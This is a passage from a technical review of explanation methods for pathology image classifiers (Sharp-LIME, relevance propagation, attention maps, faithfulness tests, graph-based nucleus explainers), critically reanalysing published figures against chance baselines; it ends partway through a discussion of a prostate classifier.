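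Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that LIME cannot explain predictions that depend on a property of the whole image, such as those of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Stain colour and the general look of a dataset are similar properties of a whole patch. In Graziani and colleagues' training data, 63% of the PanNuke patches showed tumour, compared with about one in six lymph-node patches. A classifier could have used the look of each dataset to help predict tumour, and no map of nuclei would reveal this.

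### From super-pixels to nuclei

The choice of units strongly affects the result. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) tested several super-pixel methods on biological images and found that the regions LIME selected as relevant varied strongly. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases* (Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva, 2019) adjusted the settings by hand and usually used 20 to 40 super-pixels per patch, because the coefficients became negligible when a patch was cut into hundreds of pieces. The follow-up, *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases* (2020), used a genetic algorithm to search for better super-pixels. Graziani and colleagues consider this search too slow for clinical use.

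Sharp-LIME instead uses the outlines of the nuclei, making each nucleus one unit. It divides the remaining background into nine squares, because a single large background unit could get a large coefficient just because of its size. If an image has no outlines, a segmentation network supplies them. Each explanation uses 200 altered copies of the image and takes about ten seconds.

This choice of units also makes the maps look sharp. Each coefficient fills a whole annotated outline, so a Sharp-LIME map has crisp, nucleus-shaped patches for any classifier, including one that responds to a blurred area around the nucleus. Graziani and colleagues write that the maps reveal the classifier's "sharp, neat and high attention" to neoplastic nuclei, but the sharpness comes from the annotation.

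Five experts in digital pathology compared Sharp-LIME, LIME and Grad-CAM on a few images, and three found Sharp-LIME the easiest to understand. Two said that such explanations increased their confidence in the model's decisions. Graziani and colleagues acknowledge that five experts is a small sample. Ratings of how easy a map is to understand also reflect its plausibility, and greater confidence is a benefit only if the map is faithful to the model.

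### The weights by nucleus type

Neoplastic nuclei had an average coefficient, or weight, of 0.022 ± 0.03, and background squares −0.018 ± 0.05. Neoplastic nuclei also had significantly larger weights than the other types, with p-values below 0.001. (The paper lists these as "inflammatory, neoplastic and connective", where "neoplastic" is presumably a slip for "epithelial".)

The average weights are consistent with a classifier that uses tumour nuclei, but the spread is larger than the mean. If the ±0.03 is a standard deviation and the weights are roughly normally distributed, about 23% of neoplastic nuclei count against tumour and about 36% of background squares count in favour of it. A random neoplastic nucleus would then have a higher weight than a random background square about 75% of the time. With thousands of nuclei, a difference this size easily produces a tiny p-value.

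Part of the difference between nucleus types could also come from the patches they are in. A patch counts as tumour if it contains neoplastic nuclei, so all neoplastic nuclei are in tumour patches, while the other types are in both tumour and normal patches. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues had found that LIME weights were large when a network predicted tumour and close to zero when it did not. For example, a classifier might give every nucleus a weight of 0.02 in a tumour patch and 0 in a normal patch, regardless of type. Neoplastic nuclei would then average 0.02. If half of the inflammatory nuclei were in normal patches, inflammatory nuclei would average 0.01 and seem half as relevant, even though the classifier treated all nuclei in a patch alike. Comparing types only within the same tumour patch would remove this effect, but Graziani and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

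Nuclear size also matters, because blacking out a large cancer nucleus removes more of the image than blacking out a small lymphocyte nucleus. Graziani and colleagues split the background for this reason but did not adjust the nuclei's weights for area.

### Comparison with an untrained network

Neoplastic nuclei are the most common type in these images, so a method could favour them whatever the network does. Graziani and colleagues had seen this problem in an earlier study, *Evaluation and Comparison of CNN Visual Explanations for Histopathology*, which tested standard LIME and three kinds of class-activation map on 100 PanNuke images with at least one neoplastic nucleus. The heatmaps overlapped most with neoplastic nuclei, but the overlap was not significantly higher for a trained network than for one with random weights. They concluded that the heatmaps only appeared to agree with clinical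 features. The test was rather coarse, however, because the thresholded heatmaps covered 60% of the image on average.

They therefore applied Sharp-LIME to an untrained network as well. The weights Sharp-LIME assigned were all close to zero and differed significantly from those for the trained network. In their view, this confirms that the importance of neoplastic nuclei is not due to hidden biases in the data.

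The check does show that the weights given to each type of unit depend on training. But a randomised network probably gives almost the same output for any patch, so hiding a nucleus changes little and every type of unit gets a weight near zero. A network trained to recognise one hospital's stain could pass the same check, because its output would change when parts of the image turned black. The two studies also used different measures. Overlap after thresholding depends on where a heatmap is highest, while the weights also reflect how strongly the output responds. The change from a negative to a positive result may therefore come partly from the new measure rather than the new units.

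A stricter check would test whether neoplastic nuclei rank above the other types in the untrained network, however small the weights are. Another would use a network trained on the same patches with shuffled labels. That network would respond to the images, but the shuffled labels would not train it to favour tumour nuclei.

### Stability across reruns

LIME hides units at random, so repeating it on the same image and network gives somewhat different weights. Graziani and colleagues ran each method three times and compared the results.

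| Agreement between reruns | Standard LIME | Sharp-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, all units | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| Rank correlation, top five units | 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Intraclass correlation, top unit | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Sharp-LIME is clearly more stable, and it was also more robust when the researchers added a constant to every pixel without changing the prediction. But a rank correlation of 0.18 is low, since 1 would mean perfect agreement. A pathologist who ran the method twice on the same patch would get rather different rankings of its nuclei.

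The number of altered copies is a likely cause. If each unit is hidden in half of the copies, the standard error of its weight is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of copies and $\sigma$ is how far the classifier's output typically lies from the linear fit. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and 200 copies, the standard error is 0.028, which is more than the average weight of a neoplastic nucleus. With 10,000 copies, the number Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues had needed for reproducible weights, it would be 0.004.

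Averaging several runs would help. If the errors of different runs are independent and $r$ is the correlation between two runs, the average of $k$ runs correlates with another such average at

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If the rank correlation can be treated as an ordinary correlation, 18 runs would raise it from 0.18 to about 0.80. This would take 3,600 copies and about three minutes per patch, which is practical for research.

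Noise would also explain some of the neoplastic nuclei that seem to count against tumour. If only 18% of the variance in their weights were real, the real standard deviation would be about 0.013 instead of 0.03, and only about 4% of them would truly have a negative weight. The published averages are therefore consistent with both a classifier that uses nearly all neoplastic nuclei and one that ignores many of them or counts them against tumour.

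Graziani and colleagues defend the 200 copies on the grounds that units with large weights varied little between runs. The agreement on the top unit supports this, and a low correlation over all units is less worrying if many have weights near zero, because the order of those units is arbitrary. Their other evidence is weaker because they measured variation with the coefficient of variation, which divides the spread by the mean. A unit with a large mean therefore gets a low value even if the noise is the same for every unit.

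The low stability also weakens another of their checks. They replaced the network's weights with random values, layer by layer, and found that the order of the units no longer correlated with the original order, as should happen with a faithful method. But two runs of standard LIME on the unchanged network correlate at only 0.015, so a value near zero after randomisation is almost no evidence that LIME is faithful and only weak evidence that Sharp-LIME is.

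### Black holes in the shape of nuclei

A classifier may react to a black mask itself as well as to the loss of the nucleus, and Innani and colleagues warn that this distorts the resulting relevance. LIME is especially prone to this because it fits its model to many copies of the image, each of which can have a large share blacked out.

Sharp-LIME blacks out a nucleus exactly along its outline, so the nucleus's size and shape remain visible as a silhouette. Large, dark, irregular nuclei are signs of cancer, and the silhouette of such a nucleus keeps some of these features. If a classifier relies on nuclear size or shape, its output might hardly change when a tumour nucleus is blacked out, and Sharp-LIME would give that nucleus a low weight.

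Covering squares with black can also explain the background's negative weights, which Graziani and colleagues suggest arise because the background supports the "no tumour" class. Covering pale tissue with black makes a patch darker, and cancerous patches tend to be darker than normal ones. If a classifier associates darkness with cancer, its tumour score would rise when a background square turned black, and LIME would give that square a negative weight.

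In *IBO*, Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024) tested a more realistic fill. They trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on normal lymph-node tissue and used it to replace the regions that a heatmap marked as important. They tracked the tumour probability as they replaced more of these regions, and compared the result with simpler fills. For one heatmap method, Full-Grad, the average tumour probability over the process was 0.37 with the mean colour, 0.49 with black and 0.53 with generated tissue. The classifier, patches and heatmaps were the same, so the differences come from the fill.

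The generated tissue may be the fairest of the three, because it adds no visible artefact. But the generator adapts its output to the surrounding tissue, so it may have restored some tumour-like features. Afshar and colleagues' measure of image quality cannot rule this out. It rates how different the filled patch looks from the original, so a fill that left the tumour unchanged would have scored 0, the best possible value. For the most important regions, the generated tissue scored 0.038 and black scored 0.111.

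They also report that their fill put five of seven heatmap methods in the correct position (71%), compared with three (42%) for the best alternative. The reference ranking was based on each method's overlap with pathologists' tumour outlines, which measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Five of the seven methods had overlaps between 0.644 and 0.648, so their order could easily change with another sample of 100 patches. Every fill, including black, correctly placed the best and worst methods.

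### Changing cells realistically

More recent work on stained tissue generates images with different cells instead of hiding existing ones. Singhal and Rai (2026), in *CPathOGen*, trained a diffusion model on 1.4 million tiles from breast cancer slides. The model generates a tile from a map of cell positions and types and a list of measurements such as nuclear size and colour. To test a classifier, they generate two tiles that differ in only one of these inputs, using the same random starting noise, and compare the classifier's predictions.

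They tested classifiers that predict one of four molecular subtypes of breast cancer, built on three image networks of increasing accuracy. The values are the average share of probability that moved from one subtype to another:

| Image network | Number of immune cells | Nuclear enlargement | Stain brightness | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.169 | 0.120 |
| CTransPath | 0.199 | 0.188 | 0.218 | 0.085 |
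| UNI2-h | 0.257 | 0.260 | 0.246 | 0.109 |

The classifiers respond to nuclei, but they respond about as much to stain brightness, which should not matter. Singhal and Rai divide the average response to four biological changes by the average response to brightness and rotation. This ratio is above 1 for all three networks (1.07, 1.14 and 1.28), but only because the networks respond less to rotation than to brightness. When the biological changes are compared with brightness alone, the ratios are 0.92, 0.79 and 0.92.

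The method also controls some properties better than others. When a detection program counted the cells in the tiles, the total correlated with the requested number at 0.95, but the average correlation for individual cell types was only 0.61. Singhal and Rai caution that properties outside their model may change too. Because every tile is synthetic, the results describe how a classifier responds to a type of change but don't identify which nuclei in a patient's image led to its prediction.

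*SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) edits real whole-slide images in tiles of 256 pixels. It shifts the tissue in the most important tiles towards a pattern associated with another class, then runs the same model again. In slides of normal colon, editing about 6% of the tissue tiles raised the predicted probability of cancer to nearly 1. Six pathologists, blinded to the method behind each image, preferred these edits to those of competing methods in 91.7% of comparisons. The colon result shows that the added pattern is enough to change the prediction, but not which cells the model used in the original slide. One edit can also change many nuclei and the tissue between them at once.

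Work on removing objects one at a time from real images is more advanced in radiology. *Auditing Sybil* (2026) examines a model that predicts lung cancer risk from CT scans. A generator replaces individual nodules with realistic tissue, and the change in predicted risk gives each nodule's contribution. Simpler fills often produced unnatural scans and inconsistent explanations, while the contributions measured with generated fills were stable.

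*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), a study of heart ultrasound, uses a control that Sharp-LIME lacks. It replaces the marked heart chamber with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the image, does the same to another region of equal area, and subtracts the second change in the model's output from the first. This leaves only the effect specific to the chamber. The equivalent for a tumour nucleus would be to fill a slightly enlarged outline with generated stroma, which removes the silhouette, and to do the same to an equal area of nearby tissue without tumour cells. Repeating both steps with several generated fills would show how much the difference depends on the fill.

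## How much relevance falls on nuclei and how much would by chance

The effect of hiding a tumour nucleus is informative only when compared with that of hiding an equal area of other tissue, and a heatmap needs a similar comparison. Nuclei can cover almost half of a patch crowded with cells, so almost half of the relevance in an uninformative heatmap would still fall on them. Springenberg, Frommholz and colleagues (2022) report the share expected by chance beside their results in *From Modern CNNs to Vision Transformers*.

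They trained a range of networks on PatchCamelyon (PCam), a public set of 327,680 lymph-node patches from the CAMELYON16 slides. Each patch is 96 pixels (about 93 microns) wide and is labelled positive if its central 32-by-32-pixel square contains any metastatic tissue. For seven networks, they computed relevance propagation heatmaps of the positive test patches and set negative relevance to zero. They then divided each patch into three parts. A segmentation network trained on another dataset outlined the nuclei, a brightness threshold picked out the empty background, and everything else counted as tissue.

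### Mass accuracy and correlation

Mass accuracy ($m$) is the share of the total relevance that lies inside a mask. Its chance baseline is $a$, the mask's share of the image area.

The second measure, the point-biserial correlation, is the ordinary Pearson correlation between relevance and a variable that is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of relevance over all pixels, it equals

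$$r = \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{inside}} - \bar{R}_{\text{outside}}}{\sigma}\sqrt{a(1-a)} = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{m-a}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean relevance. The second form follows from the definition of $m$. It shows that the correlation depends on how uneven the heatmap is, as well as on how much relevance the nuclei receive. Take a grid of two by five pixels, four of which belong to nuclei, so that $a = 0.4$:

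| Heatmap | Relevance of the four nucleus pixels | Relevance of the six other pixels | Mass accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 3, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Two peaks | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| One peak | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0.41 |

The first two heatmaps put the same share of relevance on nuclei, but the one with two peaks has a lower correlation. The last heatmap puts all its relevance on one nucleus pixel, and its correlation is only 0.41 because the other three nucleus pixels receive none. A network that relied on a few nuclei and ignored the rest could therefore have high mass accuracy but a low correlation.

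### Seven networks slightly above chance

A random heatmap would place 0.47 of its relevance on nuclei. These are the results for the seven networks, with the ratio to chance added:

| Network | Classification accuracy | Relevance on nuclei | Ratio to chance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 90.3% | 0.49 | 1.04 | 0.006 |
| Inception V3 | 89.4% | 0.51 | 1.09 | 0.100 |
| GasHis | 89.2% | 0.52 | 1.11 | 0.093 |
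| ConvNeXt-T | 88.9% | 0.48 | 1.02 | 0.004 |
| ResNet-152x2 | 87.7% | 0.51 | 1.09 | 0.050 |
| BoTNet-50 | 87.5% | 0.49 | 1.04 | 0.044 |
| ResNet-50x1 | 86.7% | 0.50 | 1.06 | 0.040 |

Nuclei receive more relevance than either the surrounding tissue or the background, but they also cover the most area. The surrounding tissue receives between 38 and 41% of the relevance, compared with the 42% it would receive by chance. Springenberg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "all models focus on nuclei" and that the surrounding tissue and the background seem negligible.

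If each heatmap were a mixture of relevance placed entirely on nuclei and relevance spread evenly over the patch, the first part would make up $(m-a)/(1-a)$ of the total, where $m$ is the share of relevance on nuclei and $a$ is the share of the patch they cover. This is about 2% for ConvNeXt-T and 9% for GasHis. The highest correlation between the nucleus mask and relevance is 0.10, so the mask accounts for at most 1% of the variation in relevance between pixels.

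For ConvNeXt-L, the background exceeds its expected share of relevance by a larger ratio than the nuclei do. It receives 0.12 of the relevance, compared with 0.11 expected by chance (a ratio of 1.09), although rounding could account for the difference.

The conclusion still has some support. All seven networks put more relevance on nuclei, and less on the surrounding tissue, than would be expected by chance. The averages cover thousands of patches and the reported uncertainty is at most 0.01, so the differences are unlikely to be noise, except perhaps for ConvNeXt-T. The two networks with the highest correlations also did comparatively well on unfamiliar images. When Springenberg and colleagues trained the architectures on one breast cancer dataset and tested them on another, GasHis and Inception V3 reached AUCs of 0.71 to 0.75, while most of the others scored between 0.57 and 0.68. This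 is only weak evidence, because the datasets were different from PCam and GasHis contains an Inception V3 network, so their results are not independent.

Springenberg and colleagues also observe that relevance is concentrated on some nuclei and nearly absent from others, as one would expect if a network picked out cancer cells. This could explain the low correlations, as in the one-peak heatmap. It can't explain mass accuracies near 0.5, because mass accuracy includes all relevance inside the outlines, whether it falls on a few nuclei or on all of them. About half of the relevance lies outside the outlines. Some of it may fall on the cytoplasm of tumour cells or just beyond the edge of a nucleus, where it would be clinically reasonable. Measuring the relevance in a narrow ring around each nucleus would show how much.

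The more serious problem is that the outlines do not separate cancerous nuclei from healthy ones. A lymph node is full of lymphocytes, and a heatmap that highlighted only those would reach a mass accuracy of 1. So would a heatmap that highlighted every nucleus in the patch, even though only the central ninth of the patch determines the label. Heatmaps of tumour-free patches, or from an untrained network, would show how much of the 2 to 11% enrichment comes only from the nuclei's dark colour and sharp edges. Gaps in the automatic outlines are a smaller concern, because missing nuclei at random leaves the ratio to chance roughly unchanged.

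The p-values add little evidence either. Springenberg and colleagues call the correlations for GasHis and Inception V3 significant, with p-values of about 0.01. But neighbouring pixels are far from independent, and a test that treats all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image as independent gives a p-value below 0.05 for a correlation of only 0.01.

### The most accurate network and the nuclei

ConvNeXt-L was the most accurate network on PCam, but five of the other six put at least as much relevance on nuclei. Across the seven networks, the rank correlation between classification accuracy and relevance on nuclei is about 0.1. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear relationship and suggest that performance also depends on how a network combines information from the nuclei.

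The comparison between networks is also weakened because relevance propagation requires rules for each type of layer. Springenberg and colleagues had to devise an implementation for the ConvNeXt networks, Inception V3 and BoTNet-50. They describe the ConvNeXt heatmaps as having sharp peaks and slight noise. This is consistent with the formula for $r$ and the published averages, which together imply that the standard deviation of relevance is roughly seven times the mean for ConvNeXt-L but only 0.8 times the mean for Inception V3. This difference could come from the networks or from the rules. Innani and colleagues advise researchers to report the propagation rules and their settings.

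### Attention heads with a larger share on nuclei

For two vision transformers, Springenberg and colleagues used attention weights instead. A vision transformer divides the image into a grid, here 14 by 14 squares, and each of its attention heads distributes its own weights over the squares. The researchers examined one trained copy of a large transformer with 16 heads and one of a small transformer with three.

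One head of the large transformer had the highest share on nuclei, 0.61, or 1.30 times chance. But it also put 0.18 of its attention on the background, or 1.64 times chance, and its attention correlated with the nucleus mask at only 0.026. These figures imply that the standard deviation of its weights is about 11 times their mean. The ratio would be 14 if all the attention were on one of the 196 squares. The head therefore seems to put most of its attention on one or two squares per patch. These squares are somewhat more likely than chance to contain nuclei and considerably more likely than chance to be empty.

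Picking the best of 16 heads also exaggerates the effect. Four heads were below chance, three were at chance, and the average over all 16 was 0.495, or 1.05 times chance. The strongest evidence comes from a head of the small transformer, which put 0.59 of its attention on nuclei and 0.04 on background, with a correlation of 0.22. However, this transformer had the lowest PCam accuracy of the networks tested, 85.8%.

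### Overlap with tumour areas in 2025 and 2026

Later studies of lymph-node metastases mostly measure how well heatmaps agree with outlined tumour areas, and some omit the chance baseline. Costa da Silva trained three convolutional networks on PCam, VGG19 (AUC 0.968), ResNet50 (0.974) and EfficientNetB3 (0.987), and produced heatmaps for them with five variants of four explanation methods. He compared the brightest part of each heatmap with the pathologists' tumour outline on 2,847 test patches, using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranged from 0.34 for Grad-CAM on VGG19 to 0.52 for Grad-CAM++ on EfficientNetB3.

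Whether 0.52 is good depends on how much of the patch is tumour. If the tumour covers a share $t$ and a randomly placed heatmap highlights a share $h$, then

$$\text{IoU}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{ht}{h+t-ht}$$

If the tumour fills 70% of a patch, highlighting a random half scores 0.41 and highlighting the whole patch scores 0.70, which is higher than any method's average. If it fills 20%, the same two heatmaps score 0.17 and 0.20. The random score rises with the highlighted area. The scores of all five variants also rose when Costa da Silva lowered the threshold so that more pixels counted as highlighted, with Grad-CAM++ going from 0.52 to 0.56.

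He reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between a network's AUC and its IoU, and argues that networks relying on spurious features would not show this pattern. Recomputing the correlation from the published averages gives about 0.50, and the 15 values come from only three networks. For every method, IoU rose with AUC across the three networks, but three networks would fall into that order by chance one time in six. The seven networks of Springenberg and colleagues showed almost no such relationship.

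Overlap can exceed chance by much more when the target is small. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (Sun, Tessier and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that selects the 20 patches with the highest attention on each slide and classifies the slide from concepts found in them. On CAMELYON16, 87.1% of those patches lay inside the tumour. Other studies of these slides suggest a median of about 280 tumour patches among 5,000 to 27,000 patches of similar size, so on a typical slide with a metastasis, only about 1 to 5% of randomly selected patches would lie inside the tumour.

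A low share of the relevance can also be well above chance. In the brain tumour experiment of Akter and colleagues, pituitary tumours received less than 6% of the relevance. If the tumours covered 2% of the image, a share of 5% would be 2.5 times the share expected by chance, a much larger enrichment than for any network in the PCam table.

### Whether the best method depends on the metric

Costa da Silva also tested faithfulness, by replacing the most relevant pixels with the image's average colour in 100 steps and averaging the drop in the predicted probability of tumour. SHAP, in a version that compares each patch with 200 tumour-free ones, moved from third place to first:

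| Method | IoU with tumour outlines (EfficientNetB3) | Average drop in probability (all three networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, averaged over three kinds of super-pixel | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The other four kept their order, so the two kinds of test agree fairly well on these networks. Costa da Silva recommends Grad-CAM++ for routine work and SHAP where faithfulness matters most. The faithfulness ranking is the relevant one for finding out what a classifier relies on.

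Rahnfeld, Naouar and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of explainability methods for whole slide classification*, used two faithfulness tests and included a random heatmap in both. They explained a vision transformer on 17,343 patches from 38 CAMELYON16 tumour slides. The insertion test adds squares to a black image from most to least relevant. The deletion test removes them from the full image in the same order, so lower scores are better. The values are averages over slides:

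| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| RISE, best version | 0.983 | 0.229 |
| ViT-Shapley | 0.974 | 0.187 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.856 | 0.646 |
| Attention rollout, best version | 0.856 | 0.441 |
| Random | 0.774 | 0.769 |

Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers. ViT-Shapley trains another network to predict each square's average contribution across many combinations of visible squares.

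According to the abstract, ViT-Shapley performed better on both metrics, but RISE was slightly better on insertion. Rahnfeld and colleagues found neither difference between the two methods significant when they compared slides. Both differences were significant when they compared single patches, but patches from the same slide are not independent.

Integrated gradients and attention rollout tied on insertion, but rollout did much better on deletion, so its heatmaps were more faithful by that test. A pathologist would have preferred integrated gradients, which highlighted individual tumour cells in the visual assessment, whereas rollout often emphasised empty background. The head with 0.61 of its attention on nuclei also often emphasised empty background.

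Rahnfeld and colleagues warn that both tests favour RISE and ViT-Shapley, because these two methods also work by hiding parts of the image. They add that redundant tumour cells can distort the scores, as they do with LIME. ViT-Shapley also needs a surrogate, a network trained to reproduce the classifier's output when squares are missing, so its scores describe the classifier only as well as the surrogate imitates it.

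*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) proposed both an explanation method for whole slides and the metrics for judging it. The method applies integrated gradients to the squared distance between the slide's raw class scores and those of a reference input, rather than to the model's output. Squaring removes the direction of the change, so a high value does not show whether a patch supports the tumour class or counts against it.

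For their main metric, they replaced patches from tumour-free slides with patches from a tumour slide in order of relevance, and measured how soon the model classified the slide correctly. On CAMELYON16 with CLAM, a common attention model, the new method scored 0.950, the plain gradient 0.893, ordinary integrated gradients 0.891 and a random order 0.356. With a simpler attention network, the new method scored 0.965, the plain gradient 0.961 and integrated gradients 0.962. Scores varied between slides with a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the new method's lead on the second network is negligible. The metric may also favour the path-based methods, because both use tumour-free patches as their reference.

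The plain gradient did as well as integrated gradients here, but the squared gradient ranked far below integrated gradients in the 2026 benchmark of whole-slide heatmaps, which removed patches instead of replacing them. Results also changed with the tissue. Integrated decision gradients was the weakest of the five methods on lymph nodes but the best on lung adenocarcinoma with the simpler network.

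Even within one test, the result can depend on what replaces the deleted regions. On breast MRI scans, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* found that explanation methods did about as well as random masking when a fixed intensity replaced those regions, probably because the altered scans looked unnatural. It also found that gradient-based methods had a much smaller advantage over attention maps when they did not use information about the predicted class, so part of their advantage may come from that information rather than from locating the evidence better.

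## Which properties of nuclei and glands the models respond to

A heatmap can show that a network's evidence lies in a tumour nucleus, but not which property of the nucleus the network responds to. Malignant nuclei tend to be larger and darker than benign ones, so heatmaps for a network that responds to nuclear area and one that responds only to darkness could highlight the same nuclei. But the second network might fail on slides from a laboratory with a paler stain. A network could also respond to how sharply the scanner focused the nuclei, or to how closely their neighbours are packed. *MorphGen* (2025) describes nuclear size, shape and chromatin texture as central to diagnosis but often neglected by networks that learn directly from images.

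### A breast image as a graph of nuclei

In *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, Jaume, Pati and colleagues (2020) measured the properties of the nuclei that explanation methods ranked highest. They used 4,391 image regions from 325 breast slides, which three pathologists had labelled by consensus as benign, atypical or malignant.

HoVer-Net first located the nuclei, on average 1,468 per region. A network pretrained on photographs then converted an image square 18 microns wide around each nucleus into a list of numbers, to which the nucleus's position was added. Each nucleus became a node in a graph, linked to those of its five nearest neighbours that were within 12.5 microns.

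A graph neural network then updated the nodes in three rounds. If $h(v)$ is the list of numbers for nucleus $v$ and $N(v)$ its set of neighbours, each round computes

$$h_{\text{new}}(v) = \text{MLP}\Big(h(v) + \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} h(u)\Big)$$

where MLP is a small ordinary network. After three rounds, a node contains information from nuclei up to three links away, so a nucleus can receive high relevance because of its neighbours. The network averages all the nodes and predicts the class from the average. It was right for 75% of regions with three classes, and for 90% when the choice was only between benign and malignant.

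Jaume and colleagues compared four ways to rank the nuclei, plus a random selection:

- GNNExplainer searches for a small set of nuclei that is enough to keep the predicted class the same.
- GraphGrad-CAM and GraphGrad-CAM++ weight each node's features by gradients, like the methods for images.
- GraphLRP passes the output score backwards through the graph.

### The separability score step by step

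The score measures how much the top-ranked nuclei of two classes differ in a property such as size:

1. Keep the $k$ most relevant nuclei in each region.
2. Measure the property in these nuclei and make one histogram per class.
3. Calculate the Wasserstein distance between the two histograms, which is how far the values of one class would have to move, on average, to match those of the other.
4. If several measurements describe the property, average their distances. Shape, for example, has four: perimeter, roughness, eccentricity and circularity.
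5. Repeat this for $k = 5, 10, \dots, 50$ and take the area under the curve of distance against $k$.

For property $c$ with measurements $A_c$, and classes $x$ and $y$, this gives

$$S_c(x,y) = \underset{k}{\text{AUC}}\ \frac{1}{|A_c|}\sum_{a \in A_c} W\big(H_x^{(k)}(a),\, H_y^{(k)}(a)\big)$$

where $H$ is a histogram and $W$ the Wasserstein distance. Suppose the top three nuclei have areas of 30, 40 and 50 square microns in benign tissue and 60, 80 and 100 in malignant tissue. The values have to move by 30, 40 and 50, so the distance is 40. If the areas are 40, 40 and 40 in one class and 20, 40 and 60 in the other, the means are equal but the distance is 13.3. The score therefore also registers pleomorphism. In practice the measurements are first put on a common scale so that different properties can be compared.

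Jaume and colleagues summarised the scores for five properties by their maximum and their average. They also asked three pathologists to rank the properties by importance for each pair of classes, and correlated this ranking with the scores. The table adds up the results for the three pairs of classes:

| Explainer | Maximum separability | Average separability | Correlation with pathologists (at most 3) |
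|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 12.98 | 6.25 | 0.72 |
| GraphGrad-CAM++ | 9.09 | 5.85 | 1.16 |
| GraphGrad-CAM | 9.01 | 5.80 | 1.14 |
| GraphLRP | 6.07 | 4.44 | −0.87 |
| Random | 3.39 | 3.00 | −0.86 |

Nuclear size separated the classes best among the nuclei that GNNExplainer selected:

| Property | Benign and atypical | Benign and malignant | Atypical and malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3.26 | 6.24 | 3.47 |
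| Chromatin texture | 1.44 | 2.31 | 2.07 |
| Shape | 1.27 | 2.23 | 1.60 |
| Shape variation | 0.69 | 2.30 | 1.99 |
| Crowding | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

The distance has no sign, so it would be just as high if the top-ranked malignant nuclei were unusually small. The histograms show that for every method except GraphLRP, the selected nuclei were larger in malignant regions, as pathologists would expect.

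### What separability shows about the network

GNNExplainer's lead depends on one property. Without each method's highest-scoring property, the average score for the benign and malignant pair is 1.91 for GNNExplainer and 2.12 for GraphGrad-CAM++. GraphGrad-CAM++ also scores higher for the other two pairs.

Selecting a fixed number of nuclei per region could also create a difference between the classes, because atypical regions contain 635 nuclei on average and malignant regions 2,521. Suppose, for example, that nuclear size had the same bell-shaped distribution in both classes and an explainer ranked nuclei by size. At these counts, the top 25 would average 2.2 standard deviations above the mean in atypical regions and 2.7 in malignant ones. Size would seem to separate the classes even though its distribution did not differ. The random baseline cannot reveal this effect, because a random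 selection does not favour large nuclei. Selecting the top 2% of nuclei in each region would largely remove it.

The correlations with the pathologists' ranking are weak evidence because each is calculated from only five properties. The highest for any pair was 0.59, and with five points a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. GraphLRP did no better than the random selection here. One reason may be its propagation rule. Jaume and colleagues describe the rule as following positive contributions, but their printed formula uses the absolute value of every weight. If the code also uses absolute values, a nucleus that lowers the score for a class can receive positive relevance for it.

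Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. For GraphLRP, the maximum separability between atypical and malignant tissue is 1.28 and the average is 1.47, but a maximum can't be lower than an average. The *Supplementary Material for Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* says that separability falls as $k$ decreases because a lower $k$ includes less important nuclei, but by the paper's definition a lower $k$ keeps only the most important ones. If separability is lowest for the top five nuclei, the most relevant nuclei are not the most distinctive.

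A perfect separability score would not show that the network uses nuclear size. Its input was features of small image squares, not the measured areas, and larger nuclei also differ in colour and texture. If the network identified malignant nuclei by their chromatin alone, the top-ranked nuclei would still be large. To separate the effects of size and chromatin, an experimenter would have to change size while keeping chromatin constant, as Singhal and Rai tried to do with generated tiles.

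### Glands, vessels and a prostate classifier

Prostate pathologists look at glands as much as at single nuclei. Benign glands have two layers of cells, while many cancerous glands are small and have only one. In *Shedding light on the black box of a neural network*, Gallo, Krajňanský and colleagues (2023) tested whether a classifier responds to these patterns. They trained VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, to decide whether the central part of a patch contains cancer. On 87 test slides from ten patients, it reached an AUC of 0.98 for patches and 1.00 for slides.

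They covered each patch with a black square of 55 by 55 pixels at 400 positions in turn. If $f(P)$ is the network's raw score for the patch and $f(P_{ij})$ the score with the square at position $(i,j)$, the relevance is

$$M_{ij} = 2\,\sigma\big(f(P) - f(P_{ij})\big) - 1$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Relevance is therefore positive where hiding the tissue lowers the cancer score and negative where it raises it. The square is 26 microns wide at the resolution they report, which is larger than most nuclei, so the maps can identify a group of cells but not a property of one nucleus.

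From the maps, they identified seven recurring patterns. They then sampled 646 points with strong relevance and recorded the pattern at each. Four of the patterns counted towards cancer:

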